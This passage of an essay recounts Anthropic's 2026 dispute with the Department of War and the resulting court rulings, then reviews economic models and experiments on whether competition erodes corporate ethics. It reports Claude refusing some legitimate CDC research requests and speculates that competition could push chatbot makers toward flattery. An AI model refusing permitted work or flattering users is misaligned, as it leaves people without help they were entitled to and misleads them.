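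American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change a model or switch it off after delivery.

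In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human control, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can buy phone-location records from a data broker, and AI could turn millions of them into a file on every person in a city. A contract that permits all lawful uses would allow this unless the law prohibited it.

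Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk unless it gave way by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its limits on use. The government normally reserves the supply chain label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

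Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract language, writing that they were "very close".

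Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts later disagreed. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers. OpenAI had taken the contract, but some of its staff opposed the punishment of a rival.

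| | District court, San Francisco (27 August) | Appeals court, Washington (25 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law at issue | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Steps the department skipped | Serious enough to matter | Harmless error |
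| Result | The broad ban is unlawful | The department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Both courts had much the same facts. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals judges counted the refusals as evidence that Claude might be unreliable for the military, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the second law as requiring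 malice too.

Both rulings can stand. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader ban, so the rest of the government may use Claude. The department can still keep it out of military work. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured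 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

### Who constrains whom?

The government's supporters think Anthropic was trying to make a decision that belongs to elected leaders. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. The coup literature partly supports this argument. Nobody elected Amodei, and if a developer could decide in the middle of a war what the army's AI would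 do, it would hold the kind of power that worries Forethought.

But Anthropic didn't have that power. It couldn't watch the military or shut Claude down, so its real leverage was that it could refuse a sale, which Thayer accepts. The department could have bought from someone else, but it went further and tried to cut the company off from every firm that works with the military. Lin stopped this wider punishment.

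Anthropic could afford to refuse. The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon agreement had been worth at most a four-hundredth of that amount. A start-up that earned half its income from the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

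The company's refusal gave the public only limited protection, because Hegseth could turn to other suppliers. Having several suppliers makes it harder for an ambitious executive at any one company to gain control of a country's military AI, but it also strengthens an ambitious president, because the government can more easily replace a company that objects.

The appeals court's decision creates another problem for anyone who wants AI to refuse illegal orders. In support of its ruling, the majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude with restrictions against performing certain tasks. A model trained to refuse to help with a coup has the same kind of restriction, so a defence secretary could cite the decision to exclude its maker. Congress could prevent this by requiring such refusals in every military AI system.

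## Why would competition select for amoral companies, and when does the argument fail?

When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. A rival can often take profitable work that another company refuses on principle. If this happens often enough, amoral companies could grow at the expense of scrupulous ones until they hold most of a market, without anyone intending it. Economists worked on this argument long before AI, and they disagree about when it holds.

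### Survival without motives

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave the classic account of how markets select firms. Firms stay in business only if they make a profit, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and they would look like good planners even though they had just been lucky.

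The same reasoning applies to the dry cleaners in the earlier example who poured their solvent down the drain. Some might do it because they don't care about the river, and others because they don't know solvent is poisonous, but both have lower costs and are more likely to survive. Alchian's argument doesn't require human motives, so it could apply to AI systems as well as to firms.

Interviews with executives can miss the effects of competitive selection. Alchian gave the example of a rise in wages. Every businessman might truthfully say that he had not changed the size of his workforce, but firms that happened to use less labour would survive more often, so the average firm would use less. In the same way, every executive in an industry could truthfully say that competition had never changed her standards, even as the industry's standards fell.

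Alchian then added that firms adapt by imitation. Owners can't be sure why a rival succeeded, so they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. A dry cleaner who imitates a rich competitor might buy the same machines and also start dumping waste down the drain, without knowing which made the money.

Selection is less strict than it may sound, because a firm needs a profit to survive, but not the largest possible one, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. A dry cleaner who pays for disposal can survive if her rivals pay too, or if she is better than they are at something else. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, notes that mainstream economists value the article as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. But if a market removes only the firms that lose money, scrupulous firms can survive on smaller profits.

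Luck also weakens selection. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a company's survival for a century may have little to do with whether it behaved well or badly.

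### How fast could amoral firms take over?

Suppose amoral firms start with 10 per cent of a market and their sales grow faster than everyone else's by a fraction g each year. At first they sell one-ninth as much as the scrupulous firms. To hold 90 per cent, they must sell nine times as much, so the ratio has to rise 81-fold. The number of years, t, satisfies

(1 + g)^t = 81

This takes about 220 years with an advantage of 2 per cent a year, 90 years with 5 per cent, and about 24 years with 20 per cent.

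A firm whose capital is worth a year's sales would have to save about 2 per cent of its sales by behaving badly, and reinvest all of it, to grow 2 per cent faster. Over two centuries, new laws, inventions and heirs would probably matter much more than that advantage. Selection is a serious worry when bad conduct brings a large advantage, which is more likely in a young industry. If scrupulous firms doubled their sales every year and amoral ones tripled theirs, the same change would take about 11 years.

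Adaptation can be much faster, because an owner who sees what her rivals are saving can change her own practices the next day.

### Scruples as something owners buy

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explained why a decent owner might do this. He treated ethical conduct as a normal good, something people buy more of when their income rises. An owner gives up some profit to behave well, much as she might for a nicer office.

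Suppose a shoemaker earns $100,000 a year and would give up as much as a tenth of it to avoid hiring children. Adult workers cost her $8,000 a year more than children would, so she hires adults. Then her competitors hire children and cut their prices, which forces her to cut hers, and her income falls to $50,000. A tenth of that is only $5,000, so she hires children too, even though she is no greedier than before. Her lower costs now put the same pressure on other shoemakers. Similarly, if some families get ahead by sending their children to work, others may feel that they have to follow.

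Corruption spreads this way only when it lowers a firm's costs. An importer who bribes a customs official to ignore a tariff can undercut importers who pay it. The importer and the official both gain, so neither has a reason to report the other. But if an official demands a bribe for a permit the firm is already entitled to, the bribe raises the firm's costs, and the firm has good reason to complain. Both kinds of corruption can also spread when senior officials sell government jobs, because the people who plan to collect the most in bribes can offer the most.

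Firms also compete for investors' money. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise money more cheaply. For young companies that paid their running costs by issuing shares, this could decide whether they survived. AI developers that need outside money to train their next model may be similarly tempted to exaggerate.

Shleifer doubted that customers would fix the problem, since "people want cheaper shoes, and most do not care who makes them". Protests can work against a company like Nike, which earns rents from its name and can spend some of them on better conduct, but the small subcontractors that make the shoes have no such rents. He also expected little from regulation, at least where the state is weak, because a government that tries to stop firms from cutting costs usually fails. He allowed that some condemned practices may do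 no harm, since the alternative to child labour for some poor families is hunger.

He was still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through laws their governments can afford to enforce. They may also develop more generous views about what is ethical. Rich countries have largely banned child labour, which fits this account.

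This is a good argument only about harms that a society can correct later. It also depends on ordinary people sharing in the growth. If AI greatly increases output but most of the income goes to owners of capital, people's willingness to pay for good conduct might not rise with output.

### When honesty costs the same for every firm

A scrupulous owner who refuses to adapt may simply be unable to stay in business. Basu, McGavock and Zhang (2013), in *When Competition Corrupts*, modelled an industry in which the law requires each firm to install an environmental safeguard. The safeguard costs L however much the firm sells, and a firm can avoid it by paying a bribe, which they assume costs nothing. With n identical firms, each earns a profit before this cost of

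M / (n + 1)²

where M depends on demand and production costs. An honest firm breaks even when this equals L, so the largest number of firms at which honest ones can survive is

n* = √(M/L) − 1

If M is 10,000 and the safeguard costs 100, the limit is nine firms, each earning just enough to pay for the safeguard. With ten, each earns about 83 before the safeguard, so an honest firm loses 17 while a corrupt one keeps the 83. Honest owners leave, and corrupt ones replace them. If anyone may enter the industry and enough people are willing to bribe, every firm ends up corrupt.

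The change is just as abrupt when people's consciences vary. Once there are more than nine firms, anyone who would rather pay for the safeguard than bribe has to leave, and only those willing to bribe remain. Basu and colleagues connect this to India's ration shops, which are supposed to sell subsidised grain to the poor. An honest shopkeeper earns so little that the business is hardly worth running, and many owners illegally sell the grain at the market price.

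Firms in this model bribe only because it is profitable. If inspectors are honest, or the punishment for bribery is severe enough, even an industry with many competitors can remain free of bribery.

Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is like the safeguard in that a developer pays for most of it once per model, whether the model has a million customers or a hundred million. By this reasoning, developers in a market of many small companies would find thorough testing harder to afford than developers in a market of a few large ones.

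### Why tougher competition might change nothing

In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) concluded that tougher competition often has no effect on how firms behave. The usual argument that it does harm relies on the replacement effect, in which people's scruples weaken because they think someone else will do what they refuse to do. A doctor who won't write false sick notes may lose patients to one who will, and she loses more of them when patients can switch easily.

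But competition also lowers prices, so a doctor loses less money with each patient who leaves. Suppose a private clinic has 100 patients and would lose 10 of them for each pound it added to its fee. Its most profitable fee is £10 above its cost per patient, because another pound would bring in about £100 from existing patients and lose about £100 from those who left. If strictness about sick notes bothers patients as much as an extra pound would, it also loses the clinic 10 patients worth £10 each, or £100.

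If competition becomes tougher, so that the clinic would lose 50 patients for each extra pound it charged, its most profitable margin falls to £2 per patient. Strictness then costs it 50 patients worth £2 each, which is still £100. The lower stakes exactly cancel the replacement effect, so a doctor who was willing to give up £100 to keep her 100 patients honest has no reason to change her mind.

In the general proof, a measures how well a firm behaves, and W(a) is the benefit to society from each unit it sells. Each unit costs c(a) to make, and the firm's good conduct costs the customer φ(a), measured in money. Customers choose by the net price, the price plus φ(a). The firm gives weight α to the benefit to society, and α is zero for an amoral firm.

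If the firm improves its conduct and cuts its price by just enough to keep the net price the same, nobody switches. The value to the firm of each unit it sells is

net price − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)

The firm may also care about harm its rivals do, but that doesn't change while everyone buys from the same firm as before. Whatever the net price and the number of customers, then, the firm does best by choosing the conduct that maximises

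αW(a) − c(a) − φ(a)

At that point, αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a), where a prime means the change in that term from a small improvement in conduct. Demand does not appear in this equation, so new rivals or customers who switch more readily change the price the firm charges but not its conduct.

For example, let W(a) = 2√a, φ(a) = 0.5a and c = 1. A firm with α = 0.5 then maximises √a − 1 − 0.5a, which gives a = 1. An amoral firm chooses a = 0, and a firm that gives society's benefit full weight, with α = 1, chooses a = 4.

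The irrelevance result therefore shows that tougher competition doesn't make a firm with half a conscience any less ethical, not that markets produce good conduct. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) objects that markets leave society with too little moral action even when some suppliers are highly ethical, and that competitive pressure helps less ethical suppliers drive the highly ethical ones out. The first objection is compatible with the result, as the gap between 1 and 4 shows. The second concerns a case in which Dewatripont and Tirole agree that the result fails.

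Shleifer assumes that a shoemaker cares less about child labour, relative to money, when her income halves. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the relative weight an owner puts on ethics, α, is the same at every level of income. Shleifer's assumption seems better for a family that lives on the profits of one workshop, while theirs seems better for a large company with thousands of shareholders, each of whom would hardly notice a fall in its profit.

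### When a firm cannot cut its price any further

The result holds only if a scrupulous firm can lower its price when its conduct puts customers off. In the example, the scrupulous firm loses money if it charges less than its cost of 1. Its good conduct also leaves customers worse off by 0.5, so the firm breaks even at a net price of 1.5. An amoral rival breaks even at a net price of 1. If competition pushes net prices below 1.5, the scrupulous firm has to lower its standards or close.

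This table applies Dewatripont and Tirole's model to these two firms, assuming that every customer buys from one of them. Each firm's profit is divided by the total number of customers in the market.

| Customers who switch over a net price gap of 0.1 | Scrupulous firm's conduct (a) | Its price | Its market share | Its profit | Amoral firm's price | Amoral firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
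| 1.5% | 1 | 3.50 | 52.5% | 1.31 | 4.17 | 1.50 |
| 3% | 1 | 1.83 | 55% | 0.46 | 2.50 | 0.68 |
| 6% | 1 | 1.00 | 60% | 0 | 1.67 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 1.00 | 60% | 0 | 1.07 | 0.03 |

As customers become four times as ready to switch, from 1.5 to 6 per cent, the scrupulous firm's conduct stays the same. It even has more customers than the amoral firm, because it accepts a lower margin to keep people away from a firm whose conduct it dislikes. By the third row, its price has fallen to its cost. When competition gets tougher still, it can keep customers away from the amoral firm only by becoming more like it, and its conduct falls to 0.1. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the ethical bottom.

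The scrupulous firm always has the larger market share but earns less. In Alchian's terms, it is more fragile, because it makes zero profit and one bad year could cause a loss.

A non-profit organisation is in much the same position, because it spends its surplus on better conduct or lower prices and has little left to cut. If all the suppliers in a market are non-profits, the model predicts the best possible conduct. But if competition is intense, a single profit-seeking firm entering the market can lower their conduct to roughly its own level. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore suggest keeping the two kinds of organisation in separate markets to encourage good conduct.

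### Fixed prices

Some firms can't change their prices. Governments set the fees of many doctors, notaries and taxi drivers, and Dewatripont and Tirole say that fixed prices also describe some app markets fairly well. When prices are fixed and customers prefer bad conduct, tougher competition makes conduct worse, because firms can compete only through their conduct.

Suppose two firms with α = 0.5 must both charge 2 for a product that costs 1. If 5 per cent of customers would switch over a net price gap of 0.1, both firms choose a = 1. If 10 per cent would switch, both choose a = 0.25. Raising the fixed price from 2 to 3 lowers a by the same amount, because it doubles the profit on each customer and so gives firms more reason to win customers by bad conduct.

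When prices are fixed, firms with the same values can also behave very differently. Suppose two clinics earn a fixed £10 a patient and split 100 patients evenly, but all the patients would go to the more lenient clinic. If both are strict, the first to relax would gain 50 patients, worth £500, but all 100 would then get false notes. A doctor who would give up more than £500 to prevent that stays strict. But if the other clinic is already lenient, she would lose all her patients by being strict and wouldn't prevent any false notes. Both clinics might therefore be strict, or both lenient, depending only on what each expects of the other.

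A free chatbot also has a fixed price. Its maker can't offer a discount to users who are annoyed when it disagrees with them, so tougher competition may tempt the company to make the chatbot more flattering.

### Rules and penalties

The proof also assumes that people care about harm in proportion to its size. Someone who refuses to lie because lying is wrong may feel as bad about one false note as about fifty, while the profit from being lenient grows with the number of patients. Conduct then improves if new clinics open and share the same patients, because each has less to gain by breaking the rule, but it gets worse if breaking up a cartel leaves each clinic with more patients. A strict follower of Immanuel Kant, who acts as if everyone else would make the same choice, behaves equally well in any market.

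Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, reached a similar result by separating misconduct that repels people instinctively from misconduct they reason about. He suggested that money laundering may belong to the first group and selling people unsuitable financial products to the second, though he called this an open question. In his model, instinctive disgust is equally strong however much the misconduct earns, so small firms in a crowded market behave well because they would gain too little to outweigh it. In Basu and colleagues' industry, crowding had the opposite effect because a firm saved the same amount by skipping the safeguard however little it sold.

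Penalties become important when people reason about whether to commit misconduct. If regulators catch a firm, it may lose its future profits, so a firm with high margins has more to lose. In a mass market, where firms respond to new rivals by cutting prices, competition shrinks margins and weakens this deterrent, so misconduct increases. In a niche market, a firm may instead raise its price and serve only its most loyal customers. Misconduct then falls because the firm earns a higher margin and has more to lose on each sale. Thanassoulis gives credit cards as an example of a market with hundreds of competitors and high margins.

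The number of firms alone is therefore a poor guide to how they behave. In 2008, 6,619 firms were active in Britain's market for payment protection insurance, and Thanassoulis puts the fines for mis-selling it at more than £50 billion. Only 7 to 18 banks helped set LIBOR, an interest rate that affected loans around the world, but there was a scandal over that too.

### Customers who reward good conduct

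So far, good conduct has put customers off, but some customers prefer it and will pay more for fairly traded coffee or clean electricity. This gives an amoral firm a reason to behave well. Suppose good conduct adds 0.5a to the cost of each unit, and customers give the benefit to society a weight of 0.5. A firm that cares only about profit then chooses a = 1, as the scrupulous owner did earlier.

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the values of customers, workers and investors add to the owner's in shaping how a firm behaves. An engineer who accepts lower pay to work for a careful company makes it cheaper for the company to be careful, as does an investor who accepts a lower return. These influences persist even under intense competition, because behaving well earns or saves the firm money. When prices are fixed, tougher competition improves conduct, since firms have to attract customers who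 want them to behave well.

Customers can reward good conduct only if they know about it. If they have a 50 per cent chance of learning how a firm behaved, the amoral firm in the example chooses a = 0.25 instead of 1. Many customers also don't want to reward good conduct, especially when someone else suffers the harm. For example, a government that buys cameras to watch its opponents won't pay extra for a supplier that refuses to help find them.

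### Would a monopolist behave better?

Under the conditions of the irrelevance result, replacing competition with a monopoly doesn't make firms more scrupulous. Dewatripont and Tirole show that if identical firms form a cartel, they raise their prices but their ethical conduct stays the same, so society gets nothing in return for the higher prices.

In the other cases, a monopoly's rents could help by letting Shleifer's shoemaker go on hiring adults and an honest factory owner pay for the safeguard. But the owner has to want to spend the money that way. In Basu and colleagues' model, when an industry has nine firms or fewer, the share of corrupt firms is on average the same as the share of potential owners who would bribe an inspector to avoid the cost of the safeguard. If 70 per cent of them would, a monopolist chosen at random has a 70 per cent chance of being corrupt.

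Some very profitable drug companies have behaved badly when they did not need to do so to survive. Purdue Pharma, a family firm, made a fortune by playing down the risk of addiction to its opioid painkiller. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals bought the American rights to Daraprim, a treatment for parasitic infections, and raised the price 56-fold.

How a company pays its managers can matter more than how many rivals it has. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a manager who receives a fraction ξ of the profit behaves like an owner whose conscience has weight α/ξ. In the sick-note example, a manager with α = 0.5 chooses a = 1 if she keeps all the profit and a = 4 if she keeps half. A monopolist that pays its executives mostly in shares could therefore behave worse than a competitive firm that pays salaries.

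How the monopolist came to dominate also matters. A company that dominates through luck or a patent may or may not have owners willing to spend money on care, but one that won by undercutting more careful rivals probably has owners who were unwilling to. They would be under even less pressure to do so once those rivals had gone.

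## What do experiments and field studies show about competition and morals?

The models' results differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about how people weigh harm to others against money. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions, first in laboratories and then in real markets.

### The largest experiment

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams around the world to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each design needed one version with competition and one without. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, the organisers picked 50 at random, and 45 delivered working software. In January 2022 the organisers randomly assigned each of 18,123 people to one version of one experiment. To prevent selective reporting, they had published their plans beforehand and counted all 45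 results.

The designs varied widely. In one, people solved puzzles and earned £0.10 for each one they claimed to have solved. In the competitive version, they also won £0.70 if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival. The team measured how much they exaggerated. In another, 25 people competed for a £10 prize in a tedious computer task and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. A third team gave symbolic medals for performance and then measured how generous people were to their group.

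On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If behaviour follows a bell curve and 50 people in 100 fall below some moral standard without competition, about 53 fall below it with competition. A change this small would be hard to notice in a small group, but it could add up across millions of decisions.

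The effect of competition varies widely between experimental designs. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Only nine of the 45 individual experiments gave even moderately clear results, and in two of those competition made people behave better. The result of a single experiment, however large, is therefore a poor guide to the result of the next one.

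Nobody has explained most of this variation. In 26 designs, people who behaved badly were more likely to win, as in the puzzle contest, while in the other 19 their conduct made no difference to who won. Economic theory suggests that competition should do more harm in the first group. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups, but they had too few designs to rule one out.

The true average may be even smaller. The half of the designs that other teams rated most highly showed no clear effect on average. In four designs, dropout rates differed noticeably between the two versions, which can bias a comparison, and the estimate for the other 41 was only −0.066. But the participants were competing against strangers for small sums in a single sitting. An executive whose company may close if it loses to a rival is under much more pressure, and we can't infer from these experiments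 how much worse she would behave.

In Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?*, a member of one of the 45 teams describes an experiment in which people played a guessing game in pairs and then a separate game that tested their honesty. Only the losers became less honest, by 0.34 standard deviations. By the same calculation as before, 63 people in 100 would fall below the standard instead of 50. The team hadn't planned this comparison and probably had only about a hundred losers to study, and nobody had repeated it when the article appeared. The result would fit Shleifer's account, in which a shoemaker lowers her standards because her income has fallen. If the result holds, companies that are falling behind may be more likely to cut corners than the leaders.

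### The price of a mouse's life

The best-known experiment in this field dates from 2013. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech showed people in Bonn a video of mice slowly suffocating in gas, then offered them a choice between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice at stake were real and left over from animal research. Laboratories would have killed them anyway, but the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved.

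When people decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. In a second version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal; 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. When many buyers and sellers could trade with one another, sellers asked for only about €5, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). *On our reading list* also reports that trading a morally neutral good, credit at a local shop, produced no similar effect.

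Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that traders may feel less responsible for the result, may see others trading and infer that it is acceptable, or may think about the bargain instead of the mouse. Legal Planet objected that "erode" implies lasting damage, which a short experiment can't show. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results support the opposite conclusion.

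A more specific problem is that people who decided alone chose once, while traders bargained for ten rounds. Falk and Szech judged each seller by the lowest price she accepted in any round. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. They told students in Zurich that they could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but that the experimenters would then not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Some students bargained over the money and others decided alone. Within each group, some did this once and others ten times. The table gives the share who would accept 10 francs or less.

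| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no difference in a single round, and the difference of five percentage points over ten rounds could easily be due to chance. Bartling and colleagues would have found almost the same gap as Falk and Szech if they too had compared only the top-left and bottom-right figures.

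Some of the effect of repetition comes from how choices are counted. Someone with a 12 per cent chance of taking the money in each round has a 72 per cent chance of taking it at least once in ten. But when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead of the lowest, the ten-round figures were still about 57 per cent, with or without a market, so repetition also changed what people did. About 60 per cent of those who decided alone for ten rounds changed their price. In their strictest round, these people were as moral as those who chose only once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some of them treated a good decision in one round as permission for a worse one in another.

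Companies also face the same moral choice repeatedly. If repetition weakens people's scruples even when they decide alone, it would weaken a monopolist's too.

Bargaining between two people is also a poor test of the replacement effect, because either trader could save the mouse by refusing to deal. In the larger market, somebody else could step in and sell it, so the lower price there is more relevant. But that price may have been low only because the sellers who cared least about mice did most of the trading.

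### Buyers who pay to avoid harm

Every trade in the mouse experiment killed a mouse, so the only way to avoid harm was to refuse to trade. Most companies can instead make the same product less harmfully at a higher cost. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013) studied a laboratory market where sellers had this option. Six sellers competed to supply five buyers, and each product was worth 50 units to its buyer. A seller could make the product at no cost, which took 60 units from a bystander, or spend 10 units to make it without harming anyone.

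If everyone cared only about money, nobody would trade the harmless product. Instead, its share of sales settled at about 45 per cent over 24 rounds. Buyers paid more for it, but not the full extra 10 units it cost, so sellers also gave up some profit. Each sale of the harmful product saved 10 units and did 60 units of damage.

Bartling and Weber then added more sellers. Prices fell, but the harmless product's share of sales rose slightly, perhaps because buyers had more money left to spend on avoiding harm. This result agrees with Dewatripont and Tirole's conclusion that tougher competition need not worsen conduct. Making buyers look up which products were harmful had only a small effect, even when they had to pay to do so. A separate group that made the same choices outside a market chose the harmless option only slightly more often.

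The bystanders in this market were other participants in the experiment, and their losses were exact and certain. People who buy shoes or software usually have a much vaguer idea of who might suffer. The result shows that many people will pay to avoid harm when the harm is clear, but it may overstate how much they would pay in a shop.

### Car inspections in New York

In theory, competition is especially damaging when prices are fixed and customers prefer bad conduct. Vehicle emissions tests in New York State meet both conditions. The state licenses private garages to do the tests and sets the fee, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs and have it tested again, so she wants the garage to be lenient, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say.

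Garages also profit from leniency. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the following year, and those who left took their repair business elsewhere. That business was worth far more to a garage than the test fee. Servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of that as gross margin.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing facilities from 2007 to 2010. They measured competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Facilities had an average of 1.6 competitors within that distance, and at most 20. They compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model and age, with similar mileage, in the same broad postal area.

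About 93 per cent of cars passed. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, letting through about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect shrank with each extra rival but remained positive up to the sixth.

Areas with many testing facilities might have had cleaner cars or better mechanics, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Some 442 facilities tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when more facilities were nearby. Competition also had little effect on test results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

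The clearest sign came from cars built before 2001, where cheating was easier. Bennett and colleagues found that competition increased leniency significantly more for these cars than for newer ones. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets several sensors, which need substantial driving before they are ready again. Inspectors could pass an older car with two sensors unready, but a newer car with only one.

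Even so, competition from nearby garages probably accounts for only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of cars that should have failed. Even at the lower figure, fraudulent passes would make up about 1.75 per cent of all tests in New York, and the average garage's 1.6 rivals within two blocks would account for only about 0.14 percentage points of that. The true share could be larger, because drivers can go further than two blocks, so a garage with no rivals that close still faces competition.

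Bennett and colleagues also review similar results from other industries. When a third credit-rating agency entered the bond market, ratings rose, which pleased the companies that paid for them. Competing American hospitals exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list for liver transplants. Because rival hospitals did the same, patients ended up in roughly the same place on the list as if all the hospitals had been honest, but they had spent unnecessary time in intensive care.

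### Markets and trust between strangers

Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010), whose work Bartling and Weber describe, compared communities in various societies by how much of their food people bought rather than produced. Where people bought more of their food, they divided money more equally in experimental games. The researchers interpret this to mean that people can trade successfully with strangers only if they learn to treat them fairly.

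These results are compatible with the New York study. A village where people buy most of their food may have only one shop, so the comparison measures how much people trade and is weak evidence of how hard sellers compete. A garage owner who fakes an emissions test can also treat the driver fairly. The comparison can't show that trade makes people fairer either, since communities that already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to develop trade.

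### Who gets to the top?

Competition could also change who makes decisions, if ruthless people win more promotions. In a 2019 review of 92 samples, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found that people with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, were only slightly more likely to become leaders, and were slightly less effective as leaders.

A slight advantage can grow if it applies at every step of a career. Suppose a company recruits equal numbers of more and less ruthless people, and the more ruthless get 53 promotions for every 47 that go to the others, about what a correlation of 0.1 would produce. After five rounds of promotion at those odds, the more ruthless would hold about 65 per cent of the top jobs.

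Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) tested students' personalities and contacted them again more than a decade later. Those who had been selfish, combative and manipulative had gained no more power at work than anyone else. Their aggression helped them, but they were also less generous and got on worse with colleagues, which cancelled out the benefit. Such studies of ordinary careers may miss the few people who run the largest companies. A kind chief executive may also behave as an amoral one would if her investors insist on it.

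### Changed minds or changed firms?

Nearly all the experiments on competition test adaptation, because the same people take part from beginning to end. Sessions in Zurich's leprosy experiment lasted 60 or 90 minutes. In Bartling and Weber's market, sellers of the harmless product typically earned less on each sale, but they all stayed in business for the full 24 rounds. Outside a laboratory, some of them would have run out of money, and the harmless product's share of the market might have ended up far below 45 per cent even if nobody's values had changed.

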